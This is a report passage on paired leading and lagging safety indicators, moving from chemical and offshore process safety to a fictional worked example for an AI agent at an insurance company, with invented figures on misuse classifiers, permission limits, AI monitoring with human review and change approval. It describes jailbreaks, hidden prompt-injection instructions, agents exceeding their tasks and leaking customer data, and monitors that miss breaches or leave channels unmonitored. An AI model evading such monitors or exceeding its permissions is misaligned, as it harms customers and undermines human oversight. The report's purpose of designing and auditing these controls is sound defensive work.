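HSE ran a similar programme offshore because it thought safety performance there had stagnated, according to the page for its *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). It inspected 13 production operators between January 2022 and May 2024 and made one more inspection in October 2024. The operators represented the range of business models and types of installation in British waters.

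Inspectors found that the industry understood the importance of leadership in process safety but had room for improvement in several common areas, according to SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK's HSE Energy Division)*. HSE gave no scores and did not compare operators with each other, so there is no figure for how many had adequate indicators, and the results can't be compared with the COMAH ratings. In the announcement of the findings (HSE, 2025), HSE's energy director said one of the main successes was that companies were now engaging with each other far more than before.

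### How targets and pay distort the figures

Travers says companies did not understand how indicators, and especially targets, would affect their workforce. People change their behaviour to appear successful. They may manipulate the data or argue about whether it is right, and managers then spend their time on the dispute instead of the plant.

The explosives group saw this with near misses. Some organisations set a target for the number of reports, hoping to learn about more problems. Staff met the target by reporting trivial matters, which obscured the more serious incidents. A target for fewer near misses would be no better, because staff could meet it by not reporting them.

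#### Activities are easier to distort than failures

Hopkins argues that people can raise a count of safety activities in good conscience by doing each one less well. Suppose a supervisor has to inspect 20 work areas a month but has time to do only ten properly. By spending half as long on each, the supervisor can truthfully report 20 inspections, and may sincerely believe that this is what the company wants.

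Hopkins considers counts of failures harder to manipulate in this way because doing so takes some dishonesty. If an alarm didn't sound when a tank was overfilling, someone would have to leave the event out or describe it as something else to keep it from being counted.

This is a problem for dual assurance because most of its leading indicators measure activities. If the quality of an activity drops and the control starts to fail, the lagging indicator should show it. But this safeguard is weaker when the lagging indicator counts failures found by tests, because a less thorough test also finds fewer faults. People can also leave real failures out of the records without meaning to deceive anyone. Supervisors at Buncefield often didn't log a stuck gauge if they could free it quickly.

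Small details in how an indicator is defined can make it easier or harder to distort. If a company counts only overdue actions, a manager can improve the figure by extending the deadlines. The measures in CCPS's survey also count actions with an approved extension, so extending a deadline doesn't improve the figure.

#### Good news and green lights

Threlfall and Bridgewater say that outsiders such as corporate auditors find it very hard to verify indicator data. A preference for good news can skew the figures, consciously or not. They advise companies to ask who collects the data and whether that person is independent. For example, someone from another department could repeat a sample of the inspections and compare the results.

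Whewell warns that senior managers may expect every traffic light to be green, and that staff will then give them what they expect. He says "greens are not always good" and recommends caution about performance that looks too perfect. The explosives group thought an indicator that stays healthy for a long time is "not a good sign" and might need replacing.

An indicator can also stay green because people are doing the work well, so managers should check the data before they drop the indicator. In CCPS's survey, 12 of the 33 companies that answered said they changed measures once performance improved. Companies often kept collecting the old figures in the background to check that the improvement lasted.

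#### Should pay depend on the indicators?

BP's bonus scheme at Texas City rewarded a low injury rate while process safety was getting worse. Webb (2008) reports in *Process Safety Performance Indicators* that Hopkins still advocates linking senior managers' pay to process safety indicators. He thinks even small sums work because they affect managers' reputation and pride. He also warns that managers may then try to improve the measure instead of safety.

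No indicator is entirely safe to link to pay. A bonus for completing activities encourages hurried work, and a bonus for few failures discourages reporting. A company that links pay to indicators therefore needs independent checks on the data. It should be particularly careful about giving bonuses for low failure counts to the people who report the failures.

### A case reported as working: Basell

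Webb worked for Basell, a plastics manufacturer with 6,800 employees and operations in 19 countries. The company began developing indicators in 2003 at its site in Carrington, near Manchester, which had three plants and about 150 people. Basell's injury rate had been falling, but there were still deaths at its sites around the world, and senior managers seemed less interested in leaks and fires than in minor injuries.

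Basell started with seven lagging indicators:

- fires and explosions involving process materials;
- electrical faults that caused a fire or explosion or stopped equipment;
- releases of flammable material indoors;
- releases of flammable material outdoors;
- releases that could harm the environment;
- occasions when a protective system, such as a relief valve, had to act;
- unplanned shutdowns for safety reasons.

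The company set the thresholds so that the site would record about 20 incidents a year. For example, an outdoor release of flammable material counted if it was 50 kg or more. Webb accepts that a release of 49 kg could be just as important, but says a clear limit is easier to understand and harder to manipulate than a judgement about risk.

The site had ten fires in the first year. Staff had known that fires happened, but not how many. Most were smouldering insulation that had soaked up leaking material, so the site reduced the leaks and removed the insulation around the leak points. In the second year it almost eliminated these fires.

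#### The leading indicators were harder

To choose leading indicators, Basell asked a team from different levels and departments what made them uncomfortable about process safety in their daily work. Each person who proposed a weakness had to give an example of a risk it had caused. The team listed 14 weaknesses, ranked them by risk and chose five. Shift handover was one of these, but the team couldn't find a suitable way to measure it, so they replaced it with another weakness.

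| Leading indicator: percentage of… | What happened |
|---|---|
| inspection recommendations progressed | Webb reports that the site got better at closing out findings |
| controlled inspections completed when due | Webb reports better control of the programme |
| important process safety messages that all intended readers signed within two months | Webb reports better communication with shift technicians |
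| permits to work found satisfactory on weekly safety walks | Failed, because the checklist did not distinguish well enough between good and bad permits |
| people who attended safety training by the due date | Failed, because the people who had to collect the data had not agreed to it |

Two of the five indicators therefore failed, the permit indicator because it was a poor measure and the training indicator because the people who were supposed to run it did not support it.

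#### What the case supports

Basell extended the programme to the whole company in April 2007. By September its sites had recorded 357 incidents, including 55 minor fires, 27 of which involved the same type of equipment. A site that had only one or two of these fires might not have noticed the pattern. This is a good argument for common definitions across a company, at least for lagging indicators; Basell let each site choose its own leading indicators.

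This evidence comes from the company itself. Webb helped to design the programme, and he gives the number of fires for the first year but not the second. The incidents were all minor, so the figures are weak evidence about the risk of a major accident. But the account of the insulation fires is plausible because Webb explains what caused them and what the site changed, and he is also open about the indicators that failed.

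The case is better evidence for counting failures than for dual assurance. Basell designed its programme before HSE published the guide and did not link its leading and lagging indicators. Webb calls linked pairs a good idea but wonders whether requiring a link would make suitable leading indicators too hard to find. He thinks unconnected indicators might be good enough if each is relevant, because a major benefit at Basell was that senior managers started paying attention to process safety.

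Unlinked indicators can achieve that, but they make it harder to find out why a control is failing. If the permit checklist had been paired with a count of jobs that went wrong because of poor permits, good scores alongside frequent failures would have shown that the checklist was weak. Basell noticed the problem anyway, perhaps because the programme was small enough for people to examine each indicator.

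### HSE's later advice

Travers's later advice combines lagging indicators set at the earliest detectable deviation, as in his tank-filling example, with leading indicators for the critical tasks that people "must do". For the control of a process, he suggests:

| Lagging: the process goes outside its limits | Leading: the critical tasks |
|---|---|
| Overfilling | Operators set the controls and operating limits correctly |
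| Excess pressure or temperature | Operators monitor the process as they should |
| Low flow | Operators take the right action when the process deviates |
| Excessive corrosion | Technicians inspect and maintain the instruments and alarms |

He puts four measures in a separate group, which he calls programme indicators: the percentages of audits completed on time, audit actions closed on time, staff trained and procedures up to date. A site may still want these, but they show whether a programme is on schedule, not whether an operator set the controls correctly. His examples of critical tasks are isolating the equipment correctly for a permit to work and doing the risk assessment for a plant change.

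By this standard, several of Basell's lagging indicators start counting too late. A leak of 40 kg would not count, and neither would an alarm that sounded in time for an operator to correct the process, because Basell excluded warning devices from its count of protective systems. Counting events earlier would give the site more chances to learn, but it would also record many more than 20 events a year. Webb thought that even 20 full investigations a year would be a poor use of the site's resources, while Travers wants companies to follow up every adverse finding. A site could satisfy both by correcting each small deviation when it happens and saving full investigations for repeated or serious ones.

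The advice on leading indicators takes more work to follow. A computer can record when a tank goes above its planned level, but someone usually has to watch a fitter to know whether the isolation was correct. The explosives group found that checking permits properly took competent assessors a lot of time. A site with few assessors could check a random sample of jobs, without warning the fitters, and track few enough other indicators to leave time for these checks.

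## Can paired indicators warn of a rare major accident?

A company can choose its indicators well and collect honest figures, but still not know whether they would warn it of a major accident. When people say that indicators "work", they may mean any of three things. For the high-level alarms on petrol tanks, these would be:

- The indicator tracks the state of the control. When more alarms fail their tests, more alarms really are faulty.
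- The indicator changes before an accident. Sites whose alarms fail more tests go on to have more overfills and fires.
- Using the indicator reduces accidents. Sites that count failed tests have fewer overfills and fires than they would otherwise have had.

There is little evidence for any of these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Swuste and colleagues found little published empirical research on process safety indicators.

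### Do indicators track the state of a control?

Tests provide the most direct evidence, because a technician operates the device and sees whether it works. Norway's offshore regulator collects oil companies' test results for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves and fire detectors. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reports that industry norms typically allow 1–2% of tests to fail, so a company can see which equipment falls short.

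After Texas City, BP introduced indicators that counted high-pressure alarms and automatic control loops that were not in their normal mode, for example because operators had switched them to manual. It found that more alarms were going off than it had expected. Bellamy and Sol (2012) report this example in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, which they wrote for RIVM, a Dutch government institute, to help the country's regulator choose indicators for major hazard sites.

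Surveys can be less reliable. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory developed a 60-statement questionnaire on process safety and tried it at four multinational companies, then added data from two more. The results suggested that all six had a good safety climate, even in maintenance, which is a well-known problem at major hazard sites. This did not match the perception that some were poor performers.

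### Do indicators change before an accident?

In *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers tells companies that a good indicator programme "will serve as your crystal ball". The research supports a much weaker claim. Bellamy and Sol concluded that scientists had yet to find significant quantitative relationships between indicators and outcomes for major hazards. They describe several studies that looked for related links:

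| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety climate and injury rates, across many samples | Average correlation of −0.38 |
| Safety climate and oil or gas leaks on offshore installations | Climate explained up to a fifth of the variation in leaks |
| Supervisors' safety behaviour and failures of technical integrity | Correlation of −0.73 |
| Test results for safety equipment and oil or gas leaks offshore | No significant correlation |

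A correlation of −0.38 means differences in safety climate account for about 14% of the variation in injury rates, which mostly reflect personal safety. The figure for supervisors is much higher, but Bellamy and Sol don't give the sample size, so it is hard to judge. All three results concern what people think or how they behave, while HSE's leading indicators mostly count things like tests and repairs, so the correlations provide little evidence about those indicators.

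The result for safety equipment is less discouraging than it looks, because shutdown valves and fire detectors limit the harm after a leak has started. There is little reason to expect an installation with faulty detectors to leak more often. Its leaks would be more dangerous, but a study that counts leaks can't show this.

Bellamy and Sol also describe an analysis by Stough of more than a million records from over 100 countries. Companies with the best safety results tended to report more near misses and finish more of the resulting actions on time. The records included quality problems and other losses as well as process safety incidents. The best companies may also have been better managed overall, in which case copying their indicators would not reproduce their results.

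The Energy Institute found that near misses were not very good at predicting major accidents. It had looked at whether small losses of containment could have been bigger, and whether their number was related to the number of large ones. Mazri adds that nobody has shown a linear relationship between minor and major events in process safety.

Accident investigations usually find warning signs, but investigators already know which accident they are trying to explain. Leveson (2015) reports in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that NASA was collecting 600 measures a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and that none of them helped to predict the loss. A fair test would record the indicators before any accident occurs, and would also count the sites where the indicators turned red and no accident followed.

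#### A model that predicts a large effect

Pasman (2012), in *Process safety performance indicators*, describes a calculation for a vessel on an offshore platform that separates gas from oil and holds about five tonnes of hydrocarbons. The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Changing the platform's personnel score by a factor of two changed the calculated risk by a factor of ten.

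The effect is large because the score influences several parts of the plant at once. If an accident requires three independent controls to fail, and each becomes twice as likely to fail, the accident becomes eight times as likely. However, the model assumes that a part's failure rate doubles when the score halves, so it shows why a widespread decline would matter but doesn't show that a real platform's score would reveal one.

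Pasman reports that companies at a 2012 conference said an indicator system takes three to five years to become stable. Until then, a change in the figures may only mean that people are recording things differently. Smaller companies' figures also tend to fluctuate too much to show a trend.

### Does using indicators reduce accidents?

A 2007 Health and Safety Laboratory report, quoted by Bellamy and Sol, found suggestions that indicators improve safety but "no concrete evidence of this". In one encouraging case, the electricity company ScottishPower developed indicators using HSE's method and reported fewer unplanned outages, breakdowns and process safety incidents. However, this is one company's account, published by the regulator that promotes the method, and it doesn't compare ScottishPower with similar companies that had no such indicators.

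Five of the 17 companies in a Dutch government programme to improve worker safety significantly reduced their accidents over three years. These companies used indicators, but they also trained staff, improved workplaces and got supervisors to talk regularly with workers about safe methods. The programme was about personal safety, and nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the indicators.

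#### Norway's 25-year record

Norway has the longest record. Its regulator has published offshore safety indicators every year since 2001, including the number of oil or gas leaks above 0.1 kg per second. There were around 40 of these leaks a year just after 2000 and six in 2012. The number then stayed between five and ten a year until it dropped to four in 2023.

Vinnem, who helped design the indicators, believes the first report started a process that led to the improvement. Unions had been saying safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while managers said it had never been better. Both sides quickly accepted the published figures as fact and could then discuss what to do about them.

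The indicators can't be the whole explanation, though. From 2003 to 2007 the industry ran a campaign to reduce leaks, and there were ten leaks in 2007. Vinnem (2015), in *Analysis of hydrocarbon leaks and verification as an operational barrier*, reports that the number rose again after the campaign, although the regulator was still publishing its figures, which suggests that the campaign had an effect of its own. Progress also stalled after about 2013, which Vinnem thinks was probably related to falling oil prices. Without a similar industry that had no indicators for comparison, it is impossible to say how many leaks the indicators prevented.

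#### Why a proper trial would be difficult

Suppose each site has a major accident once in 50 years on average, and paired indicators would halve that rate. A trial comparing sites with and without the indicators would need about 2,300 site-years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That could mean following 230 sites in each group for ten years. Britain had about 950 COMAH sites in 2000, so the trial would need roughly half of them.

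The lack of proof that indicators prevent major accidents is therefore only weak evidence that they don't. Researchers could more easily study whether a particular pair of indicators helps a site find faulty controls sooner, because these faults are much more common than major accidents.

### What a clean record says about a rarely used control

Managers who want to know whether a single control works face the same shortage of events. Suppose the high-level alarm on a tank is needed once every ten years on average. If it is in reasonable condition and fails one time in ten when needed, it will fail in use about once a century, compared with about once every ten years if it does not work at all.

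The table shows the chance of seeing no failures in use, assuming that demands happen at random and the alarm's condition doesn't change.

| Time without a failure in use | Alarm that fails one demand in ten | Dead alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 90% |
| 10 years | 90% | 37% |
| 30 years | 74% | 5% |

A clean year is almost as likely with a dead alarm as with a working one, so managers learn almost nothing from it. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance that the alarm was dead, they should lower that to about 19% after one clean year and about 9% after ten, which is still high for a device meant to prevent an explosion.

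If the site also records demands on the alarm and finds there were none during the year, the clean record is no evidence that the alarm works, and the chance that it has failed is still 20%. But if the alarm is the tank's last protection, its failure raises the frequency of overfills from once a century to about once every ten years.

A company could combine the records of 50 similar alarms, which would face about five demands a year between them. If all 50 were dead, there would be less than a 1% chance of a year without a failure. The combined record is therefore good at revealing a fault that many alarms share, such as a defective batch. But if only one alarm were dead, the chance of a failure-free year would fall only from 61% to 55%, so the company would probably not notice.

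### How much more tests can show

Managers can test an alarm as often as they like. If an alarm had a 10% chance of failing each time, it would pass 30 tests in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>). After 30 tests without a failure, managers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 10%. At about one real demand every ten years, it would take about 300 years to observe 30 real demands.

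After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 60 tests without a failure to show that the probability is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

This calculation assumes that the alarm's condition stays the same. If a technician tests one alarm every three months, 30 tests take seven and a half years, and the alarm could break the day after the last test. If the site tests 30 alarms once each, the result describes the group and is weaker evidence about any single alarm.

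The tests must also resemble real demands. If 2% of a company's alarms have a fault that the test can detect and another 15% have one that it can't, technicians will find that about 2% fail, however many tests they do, but about 17% would fail in a real emergency. At Buncefield, the switch could pass its test and be out of action immediately afterwards. A site can learn more from a few realistic tests, such as raising the liquid at the sensor, than from hundreds that only sound the alarm.

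### When HSE's reading of the pair is wrong

According to HSE, a site with a poor leading indicator but a good lagging indicator is probably measuring in the wrong place. The arithmetic shows when this is bad advice.

Suppose the alarm tests are months overdue and no alarm has failed in use. Alarms that are rarely needed would probably show no failures even if some had faults that the missed tests would have found, so managers should get the tests done.

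Skipping alarm tests worsens the leading indicator but can make HSE's lagging indicator look better, because the lagging indicator includes faults found in tests.

HSE's reading works much better for activities that happen often. Suppose the storage site makes 400 product transfers a year, and many of the staff involved lack the required competence. If this caused even one transfer in 100 to fail, the site would have only about a 2% chance of a year without a failed transfer. If no transfers fail that year, the site may well be measuring the wrong skills.

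Before managers follow HSE's reading, they should estimate how many failures they would expect to see if the poor leading indicator were a genuine warning. If they would expect three or more, the chance of seeing none is at most about 5%, so a record with no failures is a reasonable basis for questioning the leading indicator. With the dead alarm, they would expect only 0.1 failures a year, so a clean record is no reason to ignore the warning.

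The same applies when both indicators are good. If a control rarely has to act, nearly all the assurance comes from testing it, and the absence of failures in use adds very little.

### Accidents that nobody has thought of

HSE's method can't warn of an accident that nobody has identified, because a scenario missing from the team's list has no indicators unless it shares controls with a listed one. Reviewing the list helps only if someone has thought of the missing scenario by then.

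Researchers in the Piedmont region of Italy suggested checking how complete the list is by counting the incidents that a site's risk analysis did not foresee. If there are several, the analysis probably has other gaps, though the count can't show what they are.

Even a known type of accident can develop without anyone noticing. Dutch inspectors analysed major hazard incidents from 2008 to 2010 and found that in more than half of them, staff could not detect the initial deviation because nothing indicated it. A site can't count deviations like these.

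### Leveson's alternative: monitor the assumptions

Leveson, whose research BP partly funded, argues that most industry guidance, including HSE's, treats an accident as a chain of failures. In her own model, accidents happen when an organisation doesn't keep a system within its safe limits, such as the maximum temperature for storing a reactive chemical. This can happen even if every component works as designed.

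She therefore defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind the system's safety has failed or is becoming dangerously weak. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. An organisation can deal with an assumption in four ways:

- Shaping actions keep the assumption true. An interlock, for example, can force two events to happen in the right order.
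- Hedging actions prepare for the assumption to fail. They include audits of whether people and equipment are behaving as the designers expected.
- Signposts are foreseeable changes, such as new construction nearby, that trigger a planned response.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned.

Leveson chooses what to monitor by asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how likely it is to fail. She distrusts estimates of likelihood, especially for new technology. Boeing, for example, assumed that a battery failure on its 787 would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000.

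#### How this would apply to Bhopal

In 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Leveson's account of the plant shows that several of its safety assumptions had already failed:

| Assumption | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Operators never fill the storage tanks more than halfway | They did not follow this rule |
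| A refrigeration unit keeps the chemical at a safe temperature | The plant had turned it off, probably to save money |
| A high-temperature alarm gives an early warning | The plant had raised the alarm's threshold when it turned off the refrigeration |
| Equipment can burn or clean escaping gas | An audit two years earlier had found the flare tower and gas scrubber among the inoperable or inadequate safety devices |

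HSE's storage indicators would have covered the last of these, because they measure whether safety equipment works when tested. The temperature alarm better shows what a pair can miss. At its new setting, the temperature had to rise much further before the alarm sounded, so it no longer gave an early warning. Both of its indicators could still have been good, because it could have passed every test at that setting and never failed in use.

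HSE's indicators for plant changes might have detected this if the plant had treated the new setting as a change that needed a risk assessment, so the two methods overlap more than Leveson's criticism suggests. Neither would have been enough alone, because Union Carbide already had the audit's findings and did not make sure anyone acted on them.

#### The case for keeping the pairs

The best defence of HSE's method is Mazri's point that cause and effect are easier to trace within a single control. Mazri calls leaving out the interactions between controls a "necessary tradeoff" for this. A pair of indicators also gives a maintenance manager something specific to count and correct.

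Leveson's method requires more from the people who use it. Almost any assumption could fail during a plant's life, so the list may be very long, and she accepts that an organisation can't check everything on it. A team can also overlook an assumption as easily as an accident scenario. The assumptions that failed at Bhopal are easy to identify in hindsight.

A site can keep its pairs and use Leveson's approach to check whether the figures still mean what managers think they mean. For a high-level alarm, the main assumptions would be:

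- the test detects the faults that would stop the alarm from working during a real overfill;
- nobody has changed the level at which the alarm sounds;
- technicians leave the alarm in working order after each test;
- no single fault can disable both the alarm and the tank's gauge.

An engineer could check the first and last of these whenever the equipment changes. A second person could check the other two after each test. If any turns out to be false, managers should stop relying on the alarm's good test results until the site corrects the problem.

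## What would paired indicators for the controls on a deployed AI system look like?

HSE offers its general model to any enterprise that needs high assurance that its systems keep working as intended. A company that lets an AI system handle customer records is such an enterprise, because it relies on safeguards that can fail unnoticed. No published work appears to apply HSG254 to AI, though companies may have tried it privately. Several proposals for driverless cars and AI models are similar, but they pair different things.

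### The nearest proposals

#### Driverless cars: a measurement and a claim

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It also requires safety performance indicators to check whether that argument still holds once the cars are on the road.

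*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A camera's miss rate of 1% is therefore not an SPI by itself, because whether that rate is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors would catch.

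They give the number of times one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian as an example of a leading measure, and the number of collisions as an example of a lagging one. HSE would count the missed pedestrian as a lagging event for that sensor. UL 4600 is closer to the view that Hopkins calls absolutist, in which anything before the accident is leading.

The standard doesn't let a company rely on lagging indicators alone, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The standard also highly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later lagging results, then adjusting the leading indicators. This approach is close to dual assurance, but the two indicators don't have to concern the same control.

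Ratiu and colleagues note that a claim in a safety case can be false even when its indicator looks fine. They suggest a second layer of indicators to monitor the first. One of these would trigger whenever a loss occurs without warning from the indicators lower down in the safety case. A company that uses HSE's pairs could do the same to find accidents that its own indicators miss.

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a violated threshold counts directly against a claim in a safety argument, but sustained good performance is usually considered only in periodic expert reviews.

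#### SaferAI: the danger of a model and the strength of its safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, pairs "key risk indicators" with "key control indicators". A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work.

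An if-then rule links the two. In a fictional example, if a model scores 60% on a hacking test called Cybench, its developer must reach a specified level of security. The developer works out that level from the amount of harm it is prepared to risk. If it can't reach the level, it must pause development until it can.

A key risk indicator works much like the threshold quantities in COMAH. A site with ten tonnes of chlorine comes under the regulations whether or not its valves work. Similarly, a high score on a hacking test calls for strong safeguards, regardless of what the developer already has in place. A key risk indicator isn't a leading indicator in HSE's sense, because it doesn't show whether anyone is maintaining a control.

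Key control indicators are closer to HSE's indicators. One measures how easily people can "jailbreak" a model, meaning trick it into giving help it should refuse. A developer could use the model's score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken interactions each month. Both measure how often the safeguard fails, but neither shows whether staff have kept it switched on and tested, so a company would still need HSE's leading indicators.

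Campos and colleagues use "risk tolerance" to mean the most harm a developer will accept, while HSE's tolerance is only the point at which managers are told about a deviation. Developers have been vague about the harm they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria based on the SaferAI scheme, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The study scored written commitments rather than practice, and some of the policies have changed since.

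#### Safety cases for AI models

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) pairs an estimate of risk with a limit above which a developer doesn't release an AI assistant. After release, a team keeps attacking the safeguards as real users might, and the developer has to strengthen them or restrict access before the estimate reaches the limit. HSE also requires managers to follow up when an indicator deviates beyond its tolerance, but it lets them decide how to respond. The safety case specifies the responses in advance.

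Cârlan and colleagues also wrote a proposal called *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. But most work on AI safety cases has little connection to what happens after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies, at most 10% of which link their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do.

| Scheme | Pairs this… | …with this |
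|---|---|---|
| HSE's guide | The upkeep of a control | The performance of the same control |
| UL 4600 | A measurement and its threshold | A claim in the safety case |
| SaferAI's framework | How dangerous the model is | How strong its safeguards must be |
| Example misuse safety case | The estimated risk after release | A limit that requires a response |

### A worked example: an AI agent at an insurance company

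The following example was invented for this report and does not come from HSE or any company. It applies Steps 2 to 4 to a fictional insurance company whose staff use an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent can search customer files, read incoming email, browse the web, send messages and change records. The company buys the model from a developer but controls the agent's tools and permissions.

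#### Step 2: what can go wrong

The company identifies three accident scenarios:

- someone uses the agent to commit fraud or attack other computers;
- the agent sends customers' data to someone who shouldn't have it;
- the agent deletes or alters records that it should leave alone.

The immediate causes are harmful requests, instructions an outsider has hidden in an email or web page, an agent that goes beyond its task, overly broad permissions, and changes that disable a safeguard.

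The company has four main control measures. Misuse classifiers check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Permission and network limits restrict what the agent can reach. An AI monitoring system looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a person. An approval process covers changes to the model and its settings.

| Control | Harmful request | Hidden instructions | Agent exceeds its task | Broad permissions | Faulty change |
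|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Permission and network limits | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Monitoring with human review | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Approval of changes | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

As in HSE's matrix, the number of ticks would be a misleading guide to a control's importance. Approval of changes has only two ticks, but one bad change could disable the other three controls.

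#### Steps 3 and 4: the pairs

The team begins by defining the outcome each control should achieve. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting harmful help, so the lagging indicator has to count the times people get it. If the team defined the outcome as screening requests, classifiers that screened everything and blocked nothing would count as a success.

| Control | Desired safety outcome | Lagging indicator: number of… | Leading indicators: percentage of… | Tolerance: report to senior managers if… | Data source |
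|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Nobody gets useful help with a harmful request | harmful requests that get through, in tests or in use | traffic that passes through the classifiers; attack tests done on schedule | any channel falls below 99.9% in a day; any test is a week late | Traffic counts from the company's network; test records; user reports |
| Permission and network limits | The agent reaches only the data, tools and websites that its task needs | times the agent gets past a limit, in tests or in use | permissions that match the approved list; tests of blocked addresses done on schedule | any mismatch lasts more than a day; any test is late | Account and network logs that the agent can't alter |
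| Monitoring with human review | A person stops every serious breach before it does lasting harm | serious breaches that the monitor misses or a person reviews too late | sessions monitored; serious alerts reviewed within 30 minutes | coverage falls below 99%; on-time reviews fall below 95% | Session and alert logs; a random sample of sessions without alerts |
| Approval of model and configuration changes | No change weakens a safeguard | changes found to have weakened a safeguard after going live | changes assessed and approved beforehand; changes followed by a repeat of the safeguard tests | anyone finds an unapproved change; a repeat test takes more than a day | Daily comparison of live and approved settings; test records |

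This gives four lagging and eight leading indicators, which is within HSE's limit. The tolerances are illustrative, and are strictest where a computer can do the checking and looser where the work depends on people being available. The company's managers would have to set their own.

The share of traffic that passes through the classifiers is probably the easiest indicator on the list to measure, but the classifiers' own log isn't enough to calculate it, because the log leaves out traffic that bypasses them. The company should count all the agent's traffic at another point in its network and compare that count with the classifiers' count for each channel.

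Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a gap of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it lasted eleven months. A daily figure for each channel could have revealed the gap on the first day if someone had put the contractors' channel on the list.

The attack tests need to resemble real use. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A user might start with innocent questions and gradually change the context. Tests of the insurance company's agent should therefore include long conversations and multi-step tasks.

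The company needs sources other than the classifiers to find failures in use, because the classifiers don't flag what they miss. These sources include complaints, reviews of random samples and reports from outsiders who find a weakness. Anthropic, for instance, takes outside reports through a disclosure form, an email address for users and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

The company should also record demands on the permission and network limits, which are the agent's attempts to exceed them. If the agent makes 50 attempts in a month and the limits stop them all, that is some evidence that the limits work. If it makes none, the assurance has to come from the tests.

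In its storage example, HSE omitted checks after a plant change to keep to two leading indicators. These checks are worth including for the AI system, even though this means combining assessment and approval into one figure, because the company can rerun most of its safeguard tests automatically within hours.

The team also has to define what counts as a change. If the developer updates the model, the insurance company's earlier test results may no longer apply, even though the company itself has altered nothing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends listing the events that require a new assessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how people use the system and new information about threats. The company could adopt this list and ask the developer to notify it of updates.

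### A month of invented figures for the monitoring pair

Suppose the agent completes 40,000 sessions in a month. The monitor covers 39,800 of them and raises a serious alert in 300. Staff review the alerts and confirm 60 serious breaches, such as sending a customer's medical details to the wrong person. They also read a random 5% of the 39,500 monitored sessions without an alert.

| Indicator | Invented figures | Result |
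|---|---|---|
| Leading: sessions monitored | 39,800 of 40,000 | 99.5%, within tolerance |
| Leading: serious alerts reviewed within 30 minutes | 288 of 300 | 96%, within tolerance |
| Lagging: breaches reviewed too late | 2 of the 12 late reviews | 2 breaches |
| Lagging: breaches the monitor missed | 4 in a sample of 1,975 sessions | About 80 in the whole month |

Both leading indicators look good, but the monitor is probably missing more breaches than it finds. Four missed breaches in a 5% sample suggest about 80 missed overall, so the monitor caught roughly 60 out of 140, or 43%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200. Even at 20, the monitor would have missed a quarter of all breaches.

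By HSE's method, the control is ineffective, because staff are doing the work on time but it isn't delivering the outcome. Reviewing alerts faster would help with the two late cases, but the other 80 require a better monitor.

Suppose three of the four missed breaches involved the agent copying customer data into messages to repair firms. Engineers could change the monitor's instructions to cover this and test the new version on the month's recorded sessions. They would also need to check how many extra alerts it raises. Four out of five alerts are already false, and if the number of alerts doubled, staff might no longer review 95% of them within 30 minutes. A fall in this leading indicator would show that the company needs more reviewers or a more precise monitor.

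Managers should also ask about the 200 unmonitored sessions. If these are a random mix, they probably contain about one breach. If they all come from a new tool that nobody connected to the monitor, an entire channel is unmonitored despite the overall figure of 99.5%.

The number of missed breaches found means little without the sample size. If staff read only 1% of next month's sessions, there would be a 45% chance of finding no missed breaches even if there were still 80. Finding none in a 5% sample would be better evidence, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 60. Reading 1,975 sessions at five minutes each takes about 165 hours, roughly a month of full-time work for one person. The company could reduce this time by sampling more heavily from sessions in which the agent sent messages or changed records.

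### What developers publish

AI developers publish a lot about their safeguards, but rarely in a form that lets outsiders track a single control over time. Most of the detail comes from a few large companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which compares 30 AI agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23.

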